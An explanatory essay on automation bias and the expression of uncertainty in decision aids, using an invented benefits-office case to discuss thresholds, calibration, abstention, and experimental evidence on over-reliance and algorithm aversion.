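# Automation bias and the expression of uncertainty in decision aids for non-expert users

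## Decision aids, their users and the terms needed

A decision aid is software that gives a person a verdict, score or recommendation for a decision. It can be a rule-based web form, a statistical model that estimates a risk, or a chatbot whose answer someone acts on. People who use such aids tend to favour the automated output over other available evidence, including their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Users without training in the subject will struggle to notice a wrong output, and an aid that can only show yes or no gives them no sign that its answer might be wrong.

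Suppose a caseworker in her third week at a benefits office opens a mother of two's application for food assistance. The screen shows "not eligible", with no reason and no indication of how certain the result is. She can confirm the refusal and move on, or hold the case and look into it, but she doesn't yet know the rules well enough to decide it herself.

The case is invented, but benefit agencies are close to using similar tools. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) reports that a civic technology nonprofit and an AI company are developing tools for the staff who run SNAP, the main food assistance programme in the United States. The stated aim is to help staff interpret complex federal rules, which the tools could do without giving a bare verdict like the one on this caseworker's screen.

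The case involves three parties: the aid, the user who acts on its output (here the caseworker), and the affected person, whom the decision is about (here the mother). The mother knows her circumstances but not how the software assessed them. The caseworker has the file and the power to decide but lacks the relevant expertise. The aid has only the data that someone entered. The mother, who never saw the aid's output, goes without the money if the refusal is wrong.

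A non-expert user is someone who acts on the aid's output without the training to reach or check the answer alone. Expertise depends on the question, so a surgeon filling in a benefits form is a non-expert. The caseworker is a non-expert who decides about others. If the mother had stayed at home and asked a chatbot whether she qualifies, she would have been both the non-expert user and the person affected. If the chatbot had wrongly told her that she does not qualify, she might never have applied, and no office would have had a refusal on record to review, as it would if the caseworker had refused her.

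American medical regulation already depends partly on who the user is. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if it meets four conditions. Two of these are that it supports a health care professional and that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it. Software for patients or caregivers does not qualify. The new caseworker could not carry out such a review using only what her screen shows.

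### From a probability to a verdict

Many aids first estimate a probability, such as the probability that an applicant is eligible, using a model built from past cases. They then answer yes if the probability is above a set threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, explains the two steps with the example of predicting the chance of rain tomorrow and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. For yes-or-no problems, the library's standard function uses a threshold of 0.5, so a developer who doesn't choose a threshold gets this one by default. The documentation warns that it is not ideal for most uses. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong yes would be and how bad a wrong no would be.

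Suppose the aid in the benefits office uses 0.5 and its probabilities are accurate. The results for four invented applicants would then be as follows.

| Applicant | Probability of being eligible | Verdict on the screen | Chance that the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | Not eligible | 3% |
| B | 0.48 | Not eligible | 48% |
| C | 0.52 | Eligible | 48% |
| D | 0.97 | Eligible | 3% |

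The caseworker sees only the verdict, which doesn't distinguish applicants like A from applicants like B. If she refuses 100 applicants like A, she turns away about three people who were entitled to the money, compared with about 48 for applicants like B. B and C are nearly identical but get opposite verdicts. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) make both criticisms about medical risk scores in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They argue that a classification treats everyone within a class as if they had the same risk, and that it separates patients who hardly differ but fall on either side of the line.

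A verdict given without a probability omits the information the user needs to decide how closely to look. The statistician Frank Harrell writes in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that a probability is its own error measure. A doctor who leaves a patient untreated at a 0.1 probability of disease knows that the probability of being wrong is 0.1. Harrell also objects that a ready-made verdict takes a choice away from the person responsible, because whoever built the classifier has already decided how much each kind of error matters. He calls classification a forced choice, a term that also fits any design in which the aid or its user must pick one of the offered verdicts and cannot record doubt.

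Bare verdicts are acceptable in some settings. Wynants and colleagues accept risk groups tied to a recommended action where there is no time to deliberate, as in emergency medicine. Harrell accepts forced choices where the answer is distinct and the evidence strong, as in software that recognises printed letters. The rules for a benefit also fix a right answer about eligibility, but the file is often incomplete, and the rules alone then do not settle the case.

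A rule-based form can hide doubt even if it calculates no probability. If the mother leaves the rent box empty and the form counts the blank as zero, her income after deductions looks higher than it is, and she gets the same firm "not eligible" as someone whose income is far above the limit. This is a default refusal, meaning a "no" given because the case was doubtful or incomplete rather than because the evidence pointed to no.

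Confidence is the probability that the aid's answer is right. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the correct answer is yes. Applicant B has a 0.48 probability of being eligible, so the confidence in "not eligible" is 0.52, only slightly better than chance.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If an aid attaches 90% confidence to each of 200 verdicts, about 180 of them should be correct. In the medical example in Wynants and colleagues, one would expect to find 30 malignancies among 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30%. The last column of the table holds only if the aid is calibrated. Calibration alone does not make an aid useful. If 60 of every 100 applicants are eligible, an aid that gives every applicant a probability of 0.6 is calibrated, but its output does not distinguish eligible applicants from ineligible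 ones.

Abstention means that the aid gives no verdict on a case and states this. Harrell supports it, writing that for a probability in the middle, the best decision is often "no decision; get more data". Abstention leaves the case open, so someone has to take it up. Referral means passing a doubtful case to a person with the time and authority to decide it. Some papers on chatbots call abstention "refusal", which can be confusing in a benefits office, where a refusal is a verdict against the applicant.

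### How users go wrong

Suppose the aid's verdict on the mother is wrong because it counted wages from a job she lost two months ago, and a letter from her former employer is in the file. If the caseworker confirms the refusal, the caseworker makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output. The psychologist Linda Skitka helped to establish the term. Her report to NASA, *Automation*, applies it both when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information and when they follow it despite contrary signs.

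A user makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. The mother has written in a margin that she pays a neighbour to look after the children, a cost that the office would deduct from her income if she could document it. The aid normally flags missing receipts, but this time it does not. The caseworker assumes that nothing is missing, so she does not ask for a receipt.

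In both examples the file contained evidence against the aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that an observer can call a user's response biased only if such evidence was available. Without the letter and the note in the margin, the caseworker would have made the same mistakes, but they would not have been due to automation bias. The paper also suggests excluding errors that come from an unreasonable workload, so the errors of a caseworker with two minutes for each file would not count as automation bias.

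Their paper also distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which the caseworker never opens the letter, from a strong form, in which she reads it but decides that the computer must be right. Anyone improving the aid needs to know which of these happened, or whether there was a letter at all. A prompt to check the file may help a caseworker who did not look, but it does nothing for one who looked and deferred to the computer. If the file contains no contrary evidence, even the most careful user cannot find any, so the aid or the office must supply it.

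Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what a user does with the advice, whatever the reason. If the caseworker confirms every "not eligible" for a month, she over-relies on the aid in each case where the verdict was wrong, whether or not she could have spotted the error from the file. Then a colleague discovers one of the errors, and she begins to distrust the aid. She under-relies on it when she overrides a correct "not eligible" for the next applicant, who earns too much, and the family later has to pay the money back. Parasuraman and Riley called the two failures misuse and disuse in 1997, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts, and older papers on automation use those words.

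Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude rather than a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. The caseworker may think poorly of the software but confirm its verdicts because her supervisor expects it. Asking users whether they trust an aid therefore does not establish whether they rely on it. The goal is what researchers call appropriate reliance, where users can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

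Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. The broader definition is following the aid when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter one, under which the user must first have reached the right decision alone and then switched to the aid's wrong one. This isolates the influence of the advice, because a user whose first decision already agreed with the aid may not have relied on it. The stricter definition cannot be applied to the new caseworker, who looked at the screen before forming her own decision. In real work, an office can usually apply only the broader definition. The office could also ask her to record her own answer before the verdict appears. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design step that makes users think before they can accept an output.

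### From cockpits to chatbots

The idea of automation bias came out of aviation. Human error contributed to many accidents, and the industry and its regulators responded by automating more of the work of flying. In her report to NASA, Skitka worried that aids introduced to reduce human error might create new kinds of it. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had already examined how pilots in a simulator made decisions with electronic checklists during an engine emergency. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, defined automation bias by the errors people make when they use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of pilots in "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace many dials.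 Later papers often draw on this group's definitions.

Automation complacency, a related term from the same field, refers to people with several tasks at once who stop watching the automated one closely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats it as overlapping with automation bias, with attention central to both.

The definition of automation bias reflects its origin in cockpit research. It refers to vigilant information seeking, which is possible only when there is other information and the user can read it. Pilots have their instruments and the training to interpret them. In one of Skitka's experiments, the student participants even knew that their other gauges were always accurate. The caseworker, however, has only a file that she partly understands, and the mother at home has even less.

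The term has since been applied well beyond trained operators. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, applies it to recruiters who take advice from software. The European Union's AI Act also mentions it, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) it is the only psychological bias the law names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for anyone, trained or not, who relies too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

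An airline gives its pilots training along with a decision aid, and an office that gives caseworkers an aid can at least set rules for its use. But anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot about any subject, without an institution in between. The chatbot may not have been built to judge eligibility for assistance. A Rutgers University report on the websites of food assistance programmes notes that designers make chatbots sound human and trustworthy, although chatbots can give incorrect information.

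Some systems now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Propel, which makes an app for people on food benefits, ran an internal trial in which it had AI agents, programs that operate websites on a user's behalf, fill in SNAP applications. Propel's *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP?* describes the trial as an exploratory test with no real applicants. To check such an agent's output, a layperson would have to check every box on the form against rules they had turned to the software to avoid learning.

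## Why non-experts accept wrong outputs

Researchers have proposed that people accept wrong outputs because their attention is limited, checking takes effort, they believe the machine is more accurate than they are, they lack confidence in their own judgement, or they feel that responsibility is shared. More than one reason may apply to a caseworker who confirms a wrong "not eligible" result, but these reasons require different remedies.

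The fact that someone followed wrong advice rarely shows why they did. In the simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. Some pilots may have complied without looking at the indicators, which would be the weak form of automation bias, while others may have looked and complied anyway, which would be the strong form. The percentages do not show how many pilots did each, and Parasuraman and Manzey noted in 2010 that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors overlook the contrary information or give it too little weight.

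### Attention and the effort of checking

If limited attention is the cause, users should miss more errors when they have other work to do at the same time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds this pattern in automation complacency, which it says practice alone does not overcome. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift.

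Removing distractions would not eliminate automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, found the bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan.

The effort of checking could explain these cases. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers", who put as little mental effort into a decision as they can. On this account, users check less as checking gets harder, even when they have time. Lyell and colleagues (2017) tested 120 final-year medical students on a simulated system for prescribing drugs. In simple scenarios, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. One reason given for the commission errors was that students looked at less of the information they could have used to verify the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as an example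 of the weak form.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments. In one of them, by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 participants chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Participants who saw a single matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not measurably worse, which can happen when the outputs people leave unchecked are right.

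To check an output, a non-expert also has to learn the subject. An experienced caseworker can compare the mother's wages with the limit in a minute, but the new caseworker first has to find out which wages count and which costs the office deducts.

### Belief in the machine and doubt about oneself

People may also follow an aid because they think its judgment is better than their own. If so, the same advice should carry more weight when it comes from a computer. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) tested this with a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert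 had no significant effect. Jovchevski and colleagues count this as support for the strong form because these players had seen the evidence and formed a view before they received the advice.

People can keep trusting an automated aid even after learning that it performs poorly. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

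How much users' belief in the superiority of computers matters seems to depend on how easily they can reach the other information. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, where all the relevant data were in plain view, people who held this belief were much more likely to follow advice that the data contradicted. In a study from 2000, the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors. The researchers attribute this to attention and effort mattering more when information is hard to obtain. In the benefits office, this would mean that the caseworker's belief in the computer matters more when an employer's letter is on the screen beside the verdict. If the letter is buried in a folder, the outcome would depend mostly on whether she looks for it.

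Users can be expected to defer most when they are least confident in their own judgement. Romeo and Conti summarise a healthcare-focused review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), as finding that people who are confident in their own decisions rely less on outside support. But when Bond and colleagues (2018) later had 30 doctors interpret heart tracings, confidence predicted accuracy among the cardiology fellows but not among the less specialised doctors.

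Deferring to a machine when unsure is arguably reasonable rather than biased. This question arises in an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts switched from their own assessment to a contradictory one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

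The experiment did not control for confidence, so the pathologists may have switched only when they had good reason to doubt themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is misplaced if it exceeds what the system can actually do, however unsure the user feels. They imagine an unsure loan officer who knows that the AI's data contain too few gig workers. If the officer still accepts a wrong verdict on a gig worker, the decision is biased, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust it. This reply applies less well to the new caseworker, who doesn't know where her aid tends to fail. Deferring may be her best choice on average, even though it leads her to wrongly refuse this mother.

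### Shared responsibility

A user who feels that the machine shares the blame may take less care. If so, making the user answerable for the result should reduce errors, but the evidence conflicts. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring by Kupfer and colleagues, cites flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In another simulation, two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone. When Kupfer and colleagues stressed responsibility in their own experiment, participants did not check significantly more. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, and they recommend making verification easier instead.

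Institutions can also give people reasons to defer to a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought that tools for predicting reoffending were not particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not call this automation bias, since it comes from incentives rather than misplaced trust. An office that investigates caseworkers every time they override an aid, but never when they follow it, would give them the same incentive, and better information about the aid's errors would not remove it.

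### When advice replaces "I don't know"

Most experiments on automation bias record whether people end up right or wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also recorded whether people answered at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people recruited online received the same six questions about films and could always decline to answer.

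The questions concerned small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so a language model would probably invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong, so following its advice could not be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable source.

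In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could choose whether to send each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b used recorded wrong answers instead. Studies 2 to 4 also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 2 explained the payment rule once and had participants report their confidence after each answer. Study 3 dropped the confidence question and repeated the payment rule with every question. Study 4 did the same but displayed the advice automatically.

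The table shows Marcoccia and colleagues' reported results. "I don't know" includes blank answers and random typing, but not hesitant guesses such as "green?".

| Study | People | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
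| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every comparison, people almost stopped answering "I don't know" when advice was available, and they gave fewer correct answers. In Study 4 without payment, people who saw no advice answered "I don't know" to 35% of the questions and got 27% right, leaving about 38% wrong. With advice, the share wrong rose to about 92%.

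With the advice, the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, so people must have accepted wrong answers to some questions they would have got right alone, not just to those where they would have said "I don't know". Yet they felt much surer of their answers. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it when there was no payment, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when there was. The wrong advice seems to have removed the doubt that might otherwise have led low-confidence users to stop.

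Payment helped a little. With payment, people asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in Study 3), and those with access to AI gave more correct answers in all three studies. Payment also made people with access to AI more willing to decline in Studies 3 and 4, but the effect was not significant in Study 2. The researchers had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no such difference in any study.

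Under the payment rule, answering makes financial sense only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The rates in the table imply that, in Study 4, people with advice lost an average of about 39 cents over six questions, while people without it lost about 4 cents. The sums are small, and larger ones might have changed behaviour more.

The main limit is that the researchers chose the questions and, in part, the model so that the advice would be wrong, so the results do not show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. The researchers did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The experiments covered only film trivia, and the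 researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up.

Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, someone who has never seen the film would not show automation bias by accepting the wrong answer, because they have no contrary evidence. But they could still have declined to accept it. Similarly, the new caseworker often cannot tell whether the verdict is right but can hold the case. Giving her a "not sure" button may achieve little if the screen already shows a confidently worded verdict.

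### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

The film experiments cannot show what people gain when the advice is good. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the quality of the advice. Their participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer 10 cents.

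Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. The model's age matters little because the researchers controlled whether it was right.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with AI and some without. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without it, although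 about half the advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They regard it as broader than automation bias. However, their figures cover only people's answers, so they don't establish whether people had stopped thinking. The 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

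The loss from incorrect advice was smaller than the gain from correct advice. If people behaved the same way whatever the aid's overall quality, these figures imply that access would raise average accuracy as long as the aid was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. Following an aid can therefore be a good policy overall even though it can mislead people in the cases the aid gets wrong.

In one of the other two experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it changed how well they told good advice from bad. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who received neither money nor feedback. Because they received both, the experiment cannot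 separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Even in this group, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 84.8% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and only 40.6% when it was set to be wrong.

In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less of it. All of them could have found the error by working through the puzzle, but a caseworker who does not know the benefit rules cannot check her file this way.

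### When people reject advice

Other research finds the opposite problem. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided or overrode it, even when it was demonstrably better than human judgement. They called this algorithm aversion. People tend to undervalue human advice as well. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's, although going further would make them more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues were therefore struck by the deference in their own experiments.

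The findings are compatible if aversion depends on seeing the aid's mistakes. A caseworker who wrongly refuses the mother may never hear of her again, in which case the error does not lower the caseworker's trust in the aid. Early experience can also affect how much users rely on an aid. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), which Romeo and Conti describe, people who first encountered a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

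Experts sometimes ignore good advice because they have well-practised judgements of their own. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues (2025), those with more experience tended to rely more on themselves. But people sometimes follow an aid even when they have a low opinion of it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI, but they still followed it.

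Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) challenge the idea that people generally tend to follow machines. In three experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people decided on teachers' employment after receiving recommendations from an algorithm or a human. According to Romeo and Conti, participants followed the algorithm selectively and were more likely to do so when its recommendation matched a stereotype. They were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores.

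Two studies, one of 124 police officers and one of 114 participants making mental health diagnoses, also found no evidence of automation bias. The researchers point instead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. Romeo and Conti object that this does not explain people like Gaube's radiologists, who followed wrong advice despite their reluctance.

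Confirmation bias requires a prior belief, and a new caseworker may have no opinion about whether a particular family qualifies. She therefore has less reason to resist the aid than an experienced officer would. But she can hold stereotypes without any training. If she already suspects that certain applicants cheat, she may question the aid's recommendations to approve them and accept its recommendations to refuse them. To detect this, the office would have to compare her overrides for different groups of applicants, because the total number would not reveal it.

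### Are novices always more prone than experts?

Novices usually do worse than experienced users, but not on every kind of error. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes that Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 papers and called automation bias "fairly robust and generic" across fields. They found that experience may reduce over-reliance but does not prevent it. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies, similarly call professional experience the most critical protective factor.

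An experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) shows that expertise gives some, but limited, protection against accepting wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

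| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the aid's suggestions were correct, and clear differences appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the images wrong. An office that watches new staff work with an accurate aid could therefore easily overestimate them.

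Experience did not protect equally against both kinds of error. Romeo and Conti report that the inexperienced radiologists made more commission errors, but omission errors were similar in all groups. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Habit may be one reason. Familiarity with a technology can make clinicians doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which draws on the review by Goddard and colleagues.

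Expertise still does not reliably protect chatbot users from automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

These comparisons provide less evidence about laypeople than they seem to. Romeo and Conti searched for studies mentioning professionals, and healthcare was the most common field. The "novices" in the mammogram study were radiologists. The film and puzzle experiments tested members of the public but had no expert comparison group. A patient or an applicant at home would probably do worse than a junior radiologist, but these studies do not measure by how much.

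Some knowledge of the subject can help non-experts. In a study by Dikmen and Burns (2022), 40 university students assessed loans with an AI, and those who received information about lending relied less on its incorrect predictions. The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Yet *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which people who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not. Instruction may reduce the errors without eliminating them.

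People who know a little about AI may be more likely to accept its wrong outputs than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 people identify aircraft with AI recommendations. People with minimal knowledge of AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to relying on it appropriately. Romeo and Conti suggest that knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject together determine whether someone over-relies on an aid or rejects it. If they are right, a new caseworker who uses chatbots every day but has not yet learned the benefit rules may be more likely to over-rely on an aid than a colleague who is new to both.

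## Why a yes-or-no system refuses when it is unsure

A caseworker who confirms whatever her screen shows passes the decision aid's errors on to applicants. Those errors depend on how the aid handles doubtful cases. If it can answer only yes or no, it has to give one of those answers even when a case is doubtful. Where the office considers it worse to pay someone wrongly than to refuse someone wrongly, the aid refuses most doubtful cases.

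### How costs set the threshold

Let p be the probability that an applicant is eligible, a the cost of a wrongful yes and b the cost of a wrongful no, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. A yes is wrong with probability 1 − p, so over many such applicants it costs an average of (1 − p) × a. A no is wrong with probability p and costs an average of p × b. Yes is the cheaper answer when

(1 − p) × a < p × b

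Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + b), so the aid should answer yes only if

p > a / (a + b)

The threshold for saying yes depends only on how bad a wrongful yes is relative to a wrongful no. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the same as scikit-learn's default. If a wrongful yes is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. If a wrongful no is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2, and the aid should approve many people who are probably not eligible.

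A verdict chosen this way is the answer with the lower expected loss, which may not be the more probable one. With a threshold of 0.8, an applicant whose probability of being eligible is 0.6 gets "not eligible", although that verdict has only a 0.4 probability of being correct. The office may have good reasons for the threshold, but a caseworker who takes "not eligible" to mean that the applicant probably doesn't qualify has misunderstood the verdict.

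The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and it applies the same two costs to everyone. A wrongful refusal does more harm to a family with no savings than to one that can wait for an appeal. When the office pays someone wrongly, it loses the money itself, and an auditor may later find the payment in its books. A wrongful refusal harms the family instead, and may leave no record except a closed file. An office that estimates the costs from the errors it hears about is therefore likely to set b too low.

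### One thousand grant applications

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications for a grant, and its aid sorts them into three groups with accurate probabilities.

| Group | Applications | Probability of being eligible | Eligible people | Ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 0.95 | 475 | 25 |
| Doubtful | 300 | 0.6 | 180 | 120 |
| Weak | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 180 |

The agency assigns 4 penalty points to a wrongful grant and 1 to a wrongful refusal, so the threshold for approval is a 0.8 probability of being eligible. The aid approves the strong group and refuses the other 500 applicants, of whom 200 are eligible. The 25 wrongful grants add 100 points and the 200 wrongful refusals add 200, for a total of 300.

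If the agency considered both errors equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the doubtful group would get the grant too. The aid would then refuse only 20 eligible people, but the agency would pay 145 ineligible ones. The agency actually considers paying an ineligible person four times as bad as refusing an eligible one. With that weighting, the errors under the more generous rule would total 145 × 4 + 20 = 600, twice the total under the strict rule. Given this weighting, the agency is right to refuse the doubtful group if it must answer yes or no.

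The next table shows the cheapest set of verdicts for other cost ratios. The applicants and their probabilities are the same in every row.

| Cost of a wrongful grant, if a wrongful refusal costs 1 | Threshold | Applications refused | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 | 325 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 145 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 500 | 200 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 1,000 | 675 | 0 |

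The system refuses the 300 doubtful applicants once a wrongful grant is considered more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. An agency that considers it only twice as bad therefore turns all of them away, although most are eligible. Because the system must answer yes or no, its refusals don't show that these cases were doubtful.

A yes-or-no verdict also makes the errors harder to correct. With a threshold of 0.8, the system wrongly refuses 180 of the 300 doubtful files and 20 of the 200 weak ones. A supervisor would find most of the errors by rechecking the doubtful files, but cannot tell from the verdict which of the 500 refused files those are.

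### Other routes to a default refusal

An aid can turn doubt into refusals even if nobody has chosen a threshold. For example, software may treat missing data as a failure, as when a form counts an empty rent box as zero. The problem grows when an applicant must pass several automatic checks. If each of five independent checks wrongly fails 2% of eligible people, almost 10% of them will fail at least one. A designer who tests each check separately will see only that it passes 98% of eligible people.

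The burden of proof can also lead a system to refuse when it is unsure. A mother who pays a neighbour to look after her children may have no receipt. If she has to prove the cost, the office assessing her claim will not deduct it, even though nothing suggests that she is lying. If the office had to disprove the cost, it would have to deduct it without a receipt. A standard of proof resembles a threshold, since "more likely than not" means a probability above 0.5. A rule that accepts only certain documents is stricter, because even a very probable claim fails without the right document.

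A refusal can also be what happens if nobody acts. An applicant receives no money until someone approves her claim, so while her case is undecided, the effect on her is the same as a refusal. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of why people leave things as they are. In one version, a person notices each criterion with some probability and gives an option credit only on criteria where it ranks first. The paper's example has three options and two criteria that favour different options. The person notices one criterion with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.9, and chooses the three options 3%, 18% and 1% of the time, keeping the default the other 78%.

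Under this rule, having many criteria is enough to favour the default, even when they all agree. If one option ranks first on ten criteria and the person notices each with probability 0.9, they choose that option only about 35% of the time. However, when Basu Mallik and colleagues also give credit for lower ranks, the default's share in their example falls from 78% to 25%. Their theory concerns consumers and they did not test it on data, so it is only a possible explanation for why a caseworker might put aside a file with conflicting evidence.

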